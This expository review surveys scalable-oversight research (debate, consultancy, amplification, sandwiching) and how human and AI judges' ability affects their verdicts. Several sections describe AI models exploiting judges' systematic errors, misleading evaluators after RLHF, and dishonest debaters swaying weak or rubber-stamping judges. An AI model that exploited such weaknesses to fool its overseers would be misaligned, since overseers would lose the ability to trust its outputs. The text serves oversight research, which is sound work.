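# Stronger human judges in debate, amplification and other scalable oversight schemes

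## How do debate and amplification rely on a human judge?

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, usually a person, can supervise an AI whose work they could not reliably check unaided. The name also covers the methods themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Each method has a protocol, a set of rules for who argues, in what order, what the overseer sees and how the overseer decides. OpenAI researchers proposed two protocols in 2018 that still shape the field, debate and amplification. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. Both take their training signal from human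 decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios and no known case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Where ordinary feedback gives out

Developers commonly steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce whatever the predictor scores highly. Raters must be able to recognise a good answer, even if they couldn't write one.

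Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by whether people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them. In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks that are hard to judge. One could judge an economic policy by growth over several years, but that is a very slow training signal.

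Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that RLHF trains a model to sound truthful if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. Random slips by the raters do limited harm because they mostly cancel out over many ratings. Systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably on certain kinds of input, are worse because the model can find them during training and be rewarded for exploiting them. Researchers call this judge hacking.

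How much of this already happens under ordinary training is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, they approved more of the models' outputs, although the outputs were barely more often correct. On one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to game, may account for a large part of the findings. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but the critics do not contest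 the incentive, which follows from how the training works.

### One question under three protocols

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One AI answers Alaska and the other, typically a copy of the same model, answers Bali. They take turns making short statements. The first AI objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, or when it reaches a fixed length. The judge then names the winner. This verdict determines the reward, with one debater gaining what the other loses, and the developer updates the model towards the play that won. After training, the developer can drop the argument and use only the opening answer.

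In the Bali and Alaska example, strong debaters should steer the exchange to the single point that decides the answer, so the judge only has to settle that point rather than survey everything relevant to the two places. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation wins only if the judge can follow it. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts to decide most debates. That model would probably learn any systematic errors the human makes.

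Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline, removes the opponent. A single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. If the consultant has to argue for Bali, the passport problem comes up only if the judge asks about it, and even then the judge has only the consultant's word. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of one expert who may be misleading them. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

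In direct answering, the judge gets no help from the stronger AI. Asked to choose between Alaska and Bali, the judge may pick Bali just because it sounds warmer. This baseline is important because a protocol that cannot beat it has not let the judge benefit from the AI's ability. Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Researchers compare the three by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. In the original game debaters choose their own answers, but to measure accuracy researchers usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds with 150 words per debater in each. Michael and colleagues let the judge comment, state a probability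 for each answer and choose when to stop. They scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who stops at 50% scores −1 and one who stops at 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, so continuing is worthwhile only while the judge is likely to learn something from another round.

### Amplification

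In amplification, the person instead splits a question into smaller ones and combines the answers. For the holiday question, they might ask one assistant how long a passport takes and another what the weather is like in each place that month. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the assistants are copies of the model in training, and the developer trains that model to predict the answer that the person and the assistants reach together. The improved model then supplies the assistants for the next round. At the start the assistants answer at random, so the person is in effect working alone. Later the person mostly coordinates, and the team stays modestly ahead of the model that is learning to imitate it. If all goes well, the result approximates a very large team of copies of that person, whose idealised form is called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). No outside score defines a good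 answer. The standard depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies, so a person who splits badly trains a model to do the same. The 2018 experiments could not test how well people split questions, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

### Standing in for an AI that is smarter than its judge

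The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI. Testing a protocol across a large gap is difficult because scoring the judge requires someone who knows the right answer, and nobody does if the AI is better than everyone. The usual workaround is "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which the model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and experts grade the result only at the end.

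Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in which participants chatted with a language model and fixed answer keys replaced the experts. They had to discard one of the five participants on each of their two tasks. The discarded participant scored 84% without help on specialised exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and 89% against 49% on timed reading questions. Both beat the model's best result, so they could not stand in for judges weaker than the model.

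The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* spells out the inference that sandwiching supports. If a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using the same protocol would give reliable supervision beyond expert level. This inference assumes that a protocol will add as much for a strong judge as for a weak one, which is one of the things in doubt.

Most experiments create the gap between judge and debaters in one of two ways. One is information asymmetry, which means hiding something from the judge that the debaters can see. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of around 6,300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the system certified as genuine,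 up to a limit of about 1.8% of an average story per round. Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge. For their AI judges, they added a "naive" judge who sees only the question and the two answers as a lower reference point, and an "expert" judge who reads the whole text as an upper one.

The trouble with hiding a text from the judge is that it doesn't reduce the judge's intelligence. A judge who lacks the story could answer the questions after reading it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass their human supervisors in ways other than what they have read.

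The alternative to hiding information from the judge is to give the judge and debaters the same information and use a weaker model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both setups across nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and three less capable models among the judges. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate generally beat direct answering, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, got a small advantage from debate or none. Results for a gap in information therefore do not automatically carry over to a gap in ability, which is the gap that matters for superhuman AI. Kenton and colleagues stress that they used no human judges, that their debaters were far from superhuman in many respects, and that they only prompted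 the models to debate and did not train them on the verdicts. Other groups have trained debaters since.

People without expertise can also serve as the weaker judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments in front of lay people and less capable AI models. They estimated the capability gap between the AI debaters and AI judges from general benchmark scores, which they call a limited measure. It still covers more than a difference in access to a text.

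### What could make a judge stronger

Judges in these experiments can be stronger or weaker in knowledge, meaning how many facts and how many of the debaters' concepts they know, or in reasoning, such as how many steps they can hold in mind and how well they weigh several uncertain considerations. Irving and colleagues show how reasoning can partly make up for missing knowledge. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. Someone with basic mathematical training could still check that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a false step that merely looks logical could slip through. They also worry about debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time.

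A judge also needs to resist misleading arguments. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, which even a knowledgeable and quick judge can have. Carro and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem, arranging for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

A judge's performance also depends on time and tools. Time alone can make a large difference. For each of the story questions that Michael and colleagues used, most annotators who had 45 seconds with the story answered incorrectly, while all those without a time limit answered correctly. But more time or better software doesn't make a person more able, and the protocol often supplies both. A debate is itself partly a tool, since it gives the judge an opponent's objections. It therefore makes sense to count time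 and tools as part of the protocol, and to ask separately about the judge's own knowledge, reasoning and resistance to misleading argument.

A scheme's ceiling is the highest AI capability at which its verdicts are still accurate enough to rely on. Would raising those three abilities in human judges raise the ceiling, and by how much compared with putting the same effort into a better protocol? One could raise them by choosing experts, training people or, more speculatively, using cognitive enhancement, which is any biological or technical way of raising general ability beyond the present human range.

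How much a stronger judge helps depends on how the judge's ability sets the ceiling on oversight. Irving and colleagues argue from complexity theory that above some threshold of judge performance, debate is limited in practice only by the capacity of the AI models. Smarter judges would add little if people are already above that threshold, but a modest improvement could help a great deal if they are just below it. Alternatively, the ceiling may rise in step with the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rates both the overseer and the AI in Elo scores, which are used in chess to calculate the chance that one player beats another. If successful oversight depended only on the gap between the two ratings, a judge who gained 100 points could oversee an AI 100 points stronger at the same level of risk. Systematic errors complicate both accounts, because a judge can improve on average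 and still keep an error that a capable debater can steer the argument towards.

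## Do stronger AI judges get more out of a debate?

The simplest way to test how much a judge's ability matters is to keep the debates the same and change the judge. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly swap one language model for another. In nearly every such experiment, stronger judges reach more correct verdicts. It is less clear whether debate improves their accuracy over answering alone by more than it does for weaker judges. That depends heavily on whether the judge has the same information as the debaters.

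### When the judge cannot see the text

In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, the strongest debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges were four models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B) and a group of people. These results are from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken all four, so the differences between judges are more informative than the percentages.

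| Judge | Direct answering, no story | Consultancy | Debate | Direct answering, whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points, the same gain as GPT-4-Turbo's, so they were 12 points more accurate than the model both with and without debate.

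Khan and colleagues also calculated each judge's gain from debate or consultancy as a share of the gain the judge would get from reading the whole story. GPT-4-Turbo captured a little over 60% in debate and about 13% in consultancy. The human judges' share in debate is between 70%, if people with the story would score 100%, and 97%, if they would score only the 89% that annotators managed on a broader set of hard questions. GPT-4-Turbo captured a larger share in debate than the weaker AI judges did. In consultancy, stronger judge models were barely more accurate and captured a smaller share.

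Part of the reason is that no judge can read the story, which keeps their accuracy without a debate low. Even GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance on its own. A stronger judge can therefore do better only by weighing the arguments better. The weaker judges were bad at this. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly when debates went past two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the most likely to change its verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers.

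The human judges had less room to improve. They got 12% of debates wrong, and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of those debates. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 2% the judge had made an invalid leap of logic (one mistake could have several causes). Better debaters could have prevented most of these mistakes, but cleverer judges would have prevented few.

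Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with varying amounts of selection and revision, and gave each an Elo score based on how often it won. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. Debates between higher-rated debaters produced more correct verdicts, because optimising for persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo all showed this trend as judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every debater rating. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants instead misled the judge more often. However, these debaters had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and Khan and colleagues do not know whether the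 result would hold for models inclined to deceive.

Training on debates is another way to make a judge stronger. Anthropic (2023) tried this on the same kind of hidden-story question, starting from versions of its Claude 2 model. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The debaters learned to convince the judge while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the gain from seeing the debate grew from about 6 points to nearly 11.

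This is fairly good evidence that a better judge gets more out of the same kind of debate, although the improvement was about 23 questions in 500 and the skill may be specific to these stories. The trained judge also coped better with debates where one debater was stronger than the other. Unlike Khan and colleagues, Anthropic found no strong tendency for judges to be more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

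### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested how well these results hold when the judge lacks ability rather than access to a text. In three of their nine tasks, the judge cannot see an article. Five others withhold nothing and cover college-level knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last mixes text and images. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also argued both sides. Debate beat consultancy on both groups of text tasks, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge.

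| Judge, weakest to strongest | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | better | worse |

On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only a judge of middling ability benefited from debate. This is weak evidence, since a single p-value of 0.037 among four judges could easily be luck. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. On the task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference either. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when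 it read the article.

Khan and colleagues had seen the same thing in earlier trials. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of ten standard tests. When GPT-4 argued before the weaker Claude 2, debate did not help, and the researchers suspected that the judge's ability to weigh arguments was the bottleneck. Carro and colleagues likewise found that weaker AI models did not correct their judgements.

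Failed debates support that suspicion, at least for logic. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge had made the logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use it. Khan and colleagues found the reverse when people judged debates about stories, where the debaters were the weak point. A judge that reasoned better would have helped with the logic problems. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and half of those errors came from ambiguous questions, which a better reasoner might not have resolved.

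Kenton and colleagues also let the judge reason step by step before deciding, but this either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suggest a weak judge that works through the problem may disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

Persuasive debaters helped less here than in the story experiments. On the hidden-article tasks, accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo scores, but debaters differed less in persuasiveness and in the accuracy they produced on tasks where nothing was hidden.

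### Why a better judge can gain less

A calculation reconciles the two sets of results. Suppose a judge is right with probability *j* when it answers alone, and would be right with probability *c* if it made full use of the debaters' ability. If the judge captures a share *r* of the difference, its accuracy with debate is *j* + *r*(*c* − *j*). A stronger judge probably has a higher *r*, because it weighs arguments better, but its higher *j* leaves less room to improve.

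If debaters would bring a perfect listener to 80% accuracy (*c*), a weak judge who gets 50% alone and captures half of the difference (*r*) ends at 65%, a gain of 15 points. A stronger judge who gets 74% alone and captures two thirds ends at 78%, a gain of 4 points. The stronger judge is still the better overseer, though an experiment that reported only gains would suggest that debate was more useful to the weak one. If *c* then rose to 95%, the stronger judge's accuracy would rise by 10 points and the weak judge's by only 7.5. This assumes that *r* stays constant as debaters pull further ahead, which none of these experiments establishes.

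Hiding the story from judges keeps *j* near 50% for all of them, so a better judge's higher *r* produces a larger gain. When nothing is hidden, *j* rises with ability, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost nothing left to gain when judging copies of itself. Gemma 7B had much more to gain, but its *r* was zero or negative.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also uses a deliberately weakened judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the feedback. The judge could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. During training, its verdicts stayed most reliable when it read an argument, an opponent's response and a further reply. They were less reliable with only the argument and response, and least reliable with the argument alone. In preliminary runs, the further reply did not help the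 ordinary judge because it was already judging well without it. With only the argument and response, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the ordinary one. Extra rounds helped the weakened judge more but did not make it as good as the ordinary one.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most direct test of how much room there is for debate to help. In its modified debate, one AI, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second, the critic, chooses whether to agree. Both then argue their case, and the judge, which sees the whole problem, rules on whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer explains its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples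 of coloured grids.

They scored judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy because the proposer was right more often than wrong, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. For each label, "correct" or "incorrect", an F1 score combines the share of answers given that label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table also shows the share of problems each model solved alone, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

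| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
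| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

The debater's lead over the judge in solving problems does not predict which judges benefited. In the first two rows the debater leads by about 9 points, yet one judge gained 14 points and the other almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic was present, and summarised its objection as if they could take it on trust.

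Where debate helped, it mostly made judges reject more wrong solutions by giving them something concrete to look at, such as an input on which the program fails. Further rounds of rebuttal after the opening criticism made no measurable difference.

In the three code pairings, only the judge that solved the most problems alone benefited, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum ability. But Gemini 3 Flash, which had by far the lowest solve rate in the table at 13%, gained just as much. Checking a proposed grid is far easier than finding the rule, so solving ability is a poor guide to judging ability. Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings and they can't fully separate it from general differences in capability. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one reduced the gain on code from 14 points to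 7.3.

### How far a judge follows a wrong critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post rewritten in June, added mathematics problems, which brought the number of comparisons to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five. The gpt-oss judge, which had gained nothing from debate on code, gained on mathematics, so whether debate helps seems to depend on how a judge handles a particular kind of task. That gain is doubtful, though, because consultancy had lowered the judge's score and debate had not raised it. The judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution and no arguments, compared with 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy.

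The post also gives the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, which was higher when the critic was right than when it was wrong. Recall was 0.903 versus 0.564 for the gpt-oss judge, 0.875 versus 0.466 for the larger Qwen pairing, and 0.775 versus 0.522 for the smaller one.

The larger Qwen judge had the biggest drop, but this does not show that it was the most easily misled. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the pairings in this way. A better critic makes fewer mistakes, and those are probably on harder questions, so each judge faces a different set of questions when its critic is wrong. Question difficulty also affects the drop within each pairing, because the judge would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

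Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably just rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. This seems to conflict with the high rates of checking in their paper. The most likely explanation is that those rates cover only correct verdicts, so they do not show how carefully a judge checked before accepting a critic's mistake. A judge that rubber-stamps a better critic still becomes more accurate, but its accuracy then depends on the critic being right and honest. A stronger judge that only recognises that the critic is usually right provides little protection against a critic that tries to mislead it.

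One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, doubted the scoring. Judges tend to approve of whatever a lone consultant argues, and that bias can lower the F1 score even of a judge who is only guessing, so debate could score higher without making the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues answered this objection well, first by calculating what guessing would score. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a judge who guessed while approving solutions at the observed rates would get 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of about 1 point, while the measured gap was 14. They also tried a measure on which guessing always scores zero, and found significant gains in all five pairings that had benefited from debate. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, at about 11 points on each logic pairing, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and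 5.0 on mathematics.

The same commenter argued that a critic free to agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, so the setup gives a grader help and doesn't test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate in training. Their results are therefore evidence about judges who receive sincere criticism, which is easier to handle than arguments from a debater rewarded for winning.

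Another commenter pointed out that the debater and judge always came from the same model family. Such pairs might communicate unusually well, which would inflate the gains, or share blind spots, which would reduce them. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and promised to test pairs from different families.

### When a little checking does harm

In a small study posted on a forum in 2026, judges who could check a few claims did worse than judges who could check none, the opposite of what we would expect if good judges check claims. The debates were about three invented worlds, each with a page of description that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge could ask a limited number of questions to another model, which had the description and said whether it supported a claim. Llama 3.3 70B played both debaters, and the judge was either the same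 model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

With the larger judge and no questions allowed, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates. It won 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With the smaller judge, it won 18.6% with no questions and 26.1% with two. The larger judge made fewer mistakes regardless of the number of questions, but allowing two questions raised its error rate nearly fivefold.

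Checking sometimes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the reasons differed between the two judges. In about 80% of these cases with the smaller judge, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and taken that as a reason to side with that debater. In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the checking model answered no. Better instructions for the checking model might remove many errors of this kind. The smaller judge's errors came from choosing the wrong claim to check and reading too much into the result, which people also do.

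A slightly stronger judge may therefore be no better at judging debates. A judge that can test isolated claims but can't yet tell which of them decide the question may put too much weight on the few results it has. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because it varied the number of questions and not the judge's intelligence. With 20 questions, the larger judge lost none of its 39 debates to the dishonest side, but with so few debates the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The experiment also had no level between 5 and 20 questions, so it can't show where in that range more checking begins to help.

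## How do human judges perform, and which ones do better?

In early experiments with human judges in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one turn and then two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges did not have full access to the information, and the debates did not make them more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work.

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result on the same kind of question, with skilled human debaters and judges who could ask for more rounds. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). When AI models did the arguing, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The judges rated the AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. The AI consultants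 were also bad at defending wrong answers, whereas human consultants with a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. A consultant who argues badly is less likely to mislead the judge, so these AI results are a poor guide to how debate and consultancy would compare with strong models.

Some judges did much better than others. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. If the two halves judged about the same number of debates, the bottom half averaged 78% or less. Part of this gap must be luck, since any ranking puts the lucky judges at the top. Two judges picked in advance, each with an 84% chance of being right on any debate, would get 36 out of 36 about once in 500 tries, but the best two in a group will do so more often. There's probably a real difference in skill, but its size is unknown. The scores don't show whether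 the better judges reasoned better, read more carefully or had more practice. Judges were also somewhat overconfident. When they gave an answer a probability of 95% or more, it was right 88% of the time.

### Judges with strong views on the topic

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a topic on which many people already have opinions, instead of science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

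The judges had to decide whether factual claims were true, for example that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing for "true" and the other for "false", and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. A single GPT-4o acted as the consultant. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the arguments.

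| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points more accurate. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), but this is because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions, and sceptics in 60.9%. The overall difference between the groups could still be due to chance, since the test of whether prior belief changed the protocol's effect gave p = 0.13.

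Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate led 61.5% to the right one if their initial confidence was low (up to 40 on a scale of 100), 50.0% if it was moderate and 33.3% if it was above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the most confident judges, but the difference from debate was not significant. Consultancy also led many more judges from a right answer to a wrong one than debate did, at every level of confidence.

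Debate also made the judges' confidence slightly more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after reading a debate and considerably worse after talking to a consultant.

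I would discount debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy somewhat, because the study can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of better judges. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and practice may have made the debate judges better at using arguments, though not better informed, since their accuracy before the arguments was about the same.

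AI judges in the same study did about as well as people after debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. When Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a particular person, with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew these details and 77.3% if they did not. Since playing a character doesn't add reasoning ability, a difference of about 8 points between judges can evidently come from something other than intelligence.

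### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues removed the problem of practice by showing each participant only one debate or consultancy. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, black hole images and supersonic aircraft. Each topic also had a general false belief that makes the false statements look plausible. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States spent the 1970s on exploratory research into supersonic flight. (In fact it banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market.)

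Carro and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts online and divided them among five experiments so that about half the participants in each began with the general false belief. Participants chose one of two statements and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with turns limited to 100 words, and answered again.

In the main result, 92 people each judged a debate alone, answering the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switching the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with the false belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true belief, although neither change is significant by itself. In a separate group of 80, consultancy barely changed accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but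 raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate corrected far more people than it misled, but the judges still did poorly. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, which is close enough to half that they could have been guessing, and those who started with the false belief were still wrong more often than right. The 9-point difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be chance in groups of this size. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward the wrong answer about 42% of the time.

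After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked people a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This could mean people had revised their general belief and not just one answer, but the change was not significant.

As in the COVID-19 study, less confident judges gained more than confident ones, but the difference of about 4 points isn't significant. Confidence after the debate was more useful. Across the judges who debated alone and those who later joined a discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Among the 27.6% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right. A developer could keep only confident verdicts, but this would discard most verdicts, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

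### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate, combining the answers each person had already given separately. Under majority voting, panel accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. After the debate, two more of the 72 panels were correct under confidence weighting than under majority voting.

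Most of the advantage of voting over a single judge is what simple statistics would predict. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such people make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Voting helps as long as the judges' mistakes differ, even if no individual judge gets better.

Discussing a debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. When groups of two to four chatted for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI judges, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

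Larger panels of AI judges were no better than small ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed several models. These judges also played different characters, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or characters helped.

### The same debates in front of AI judges

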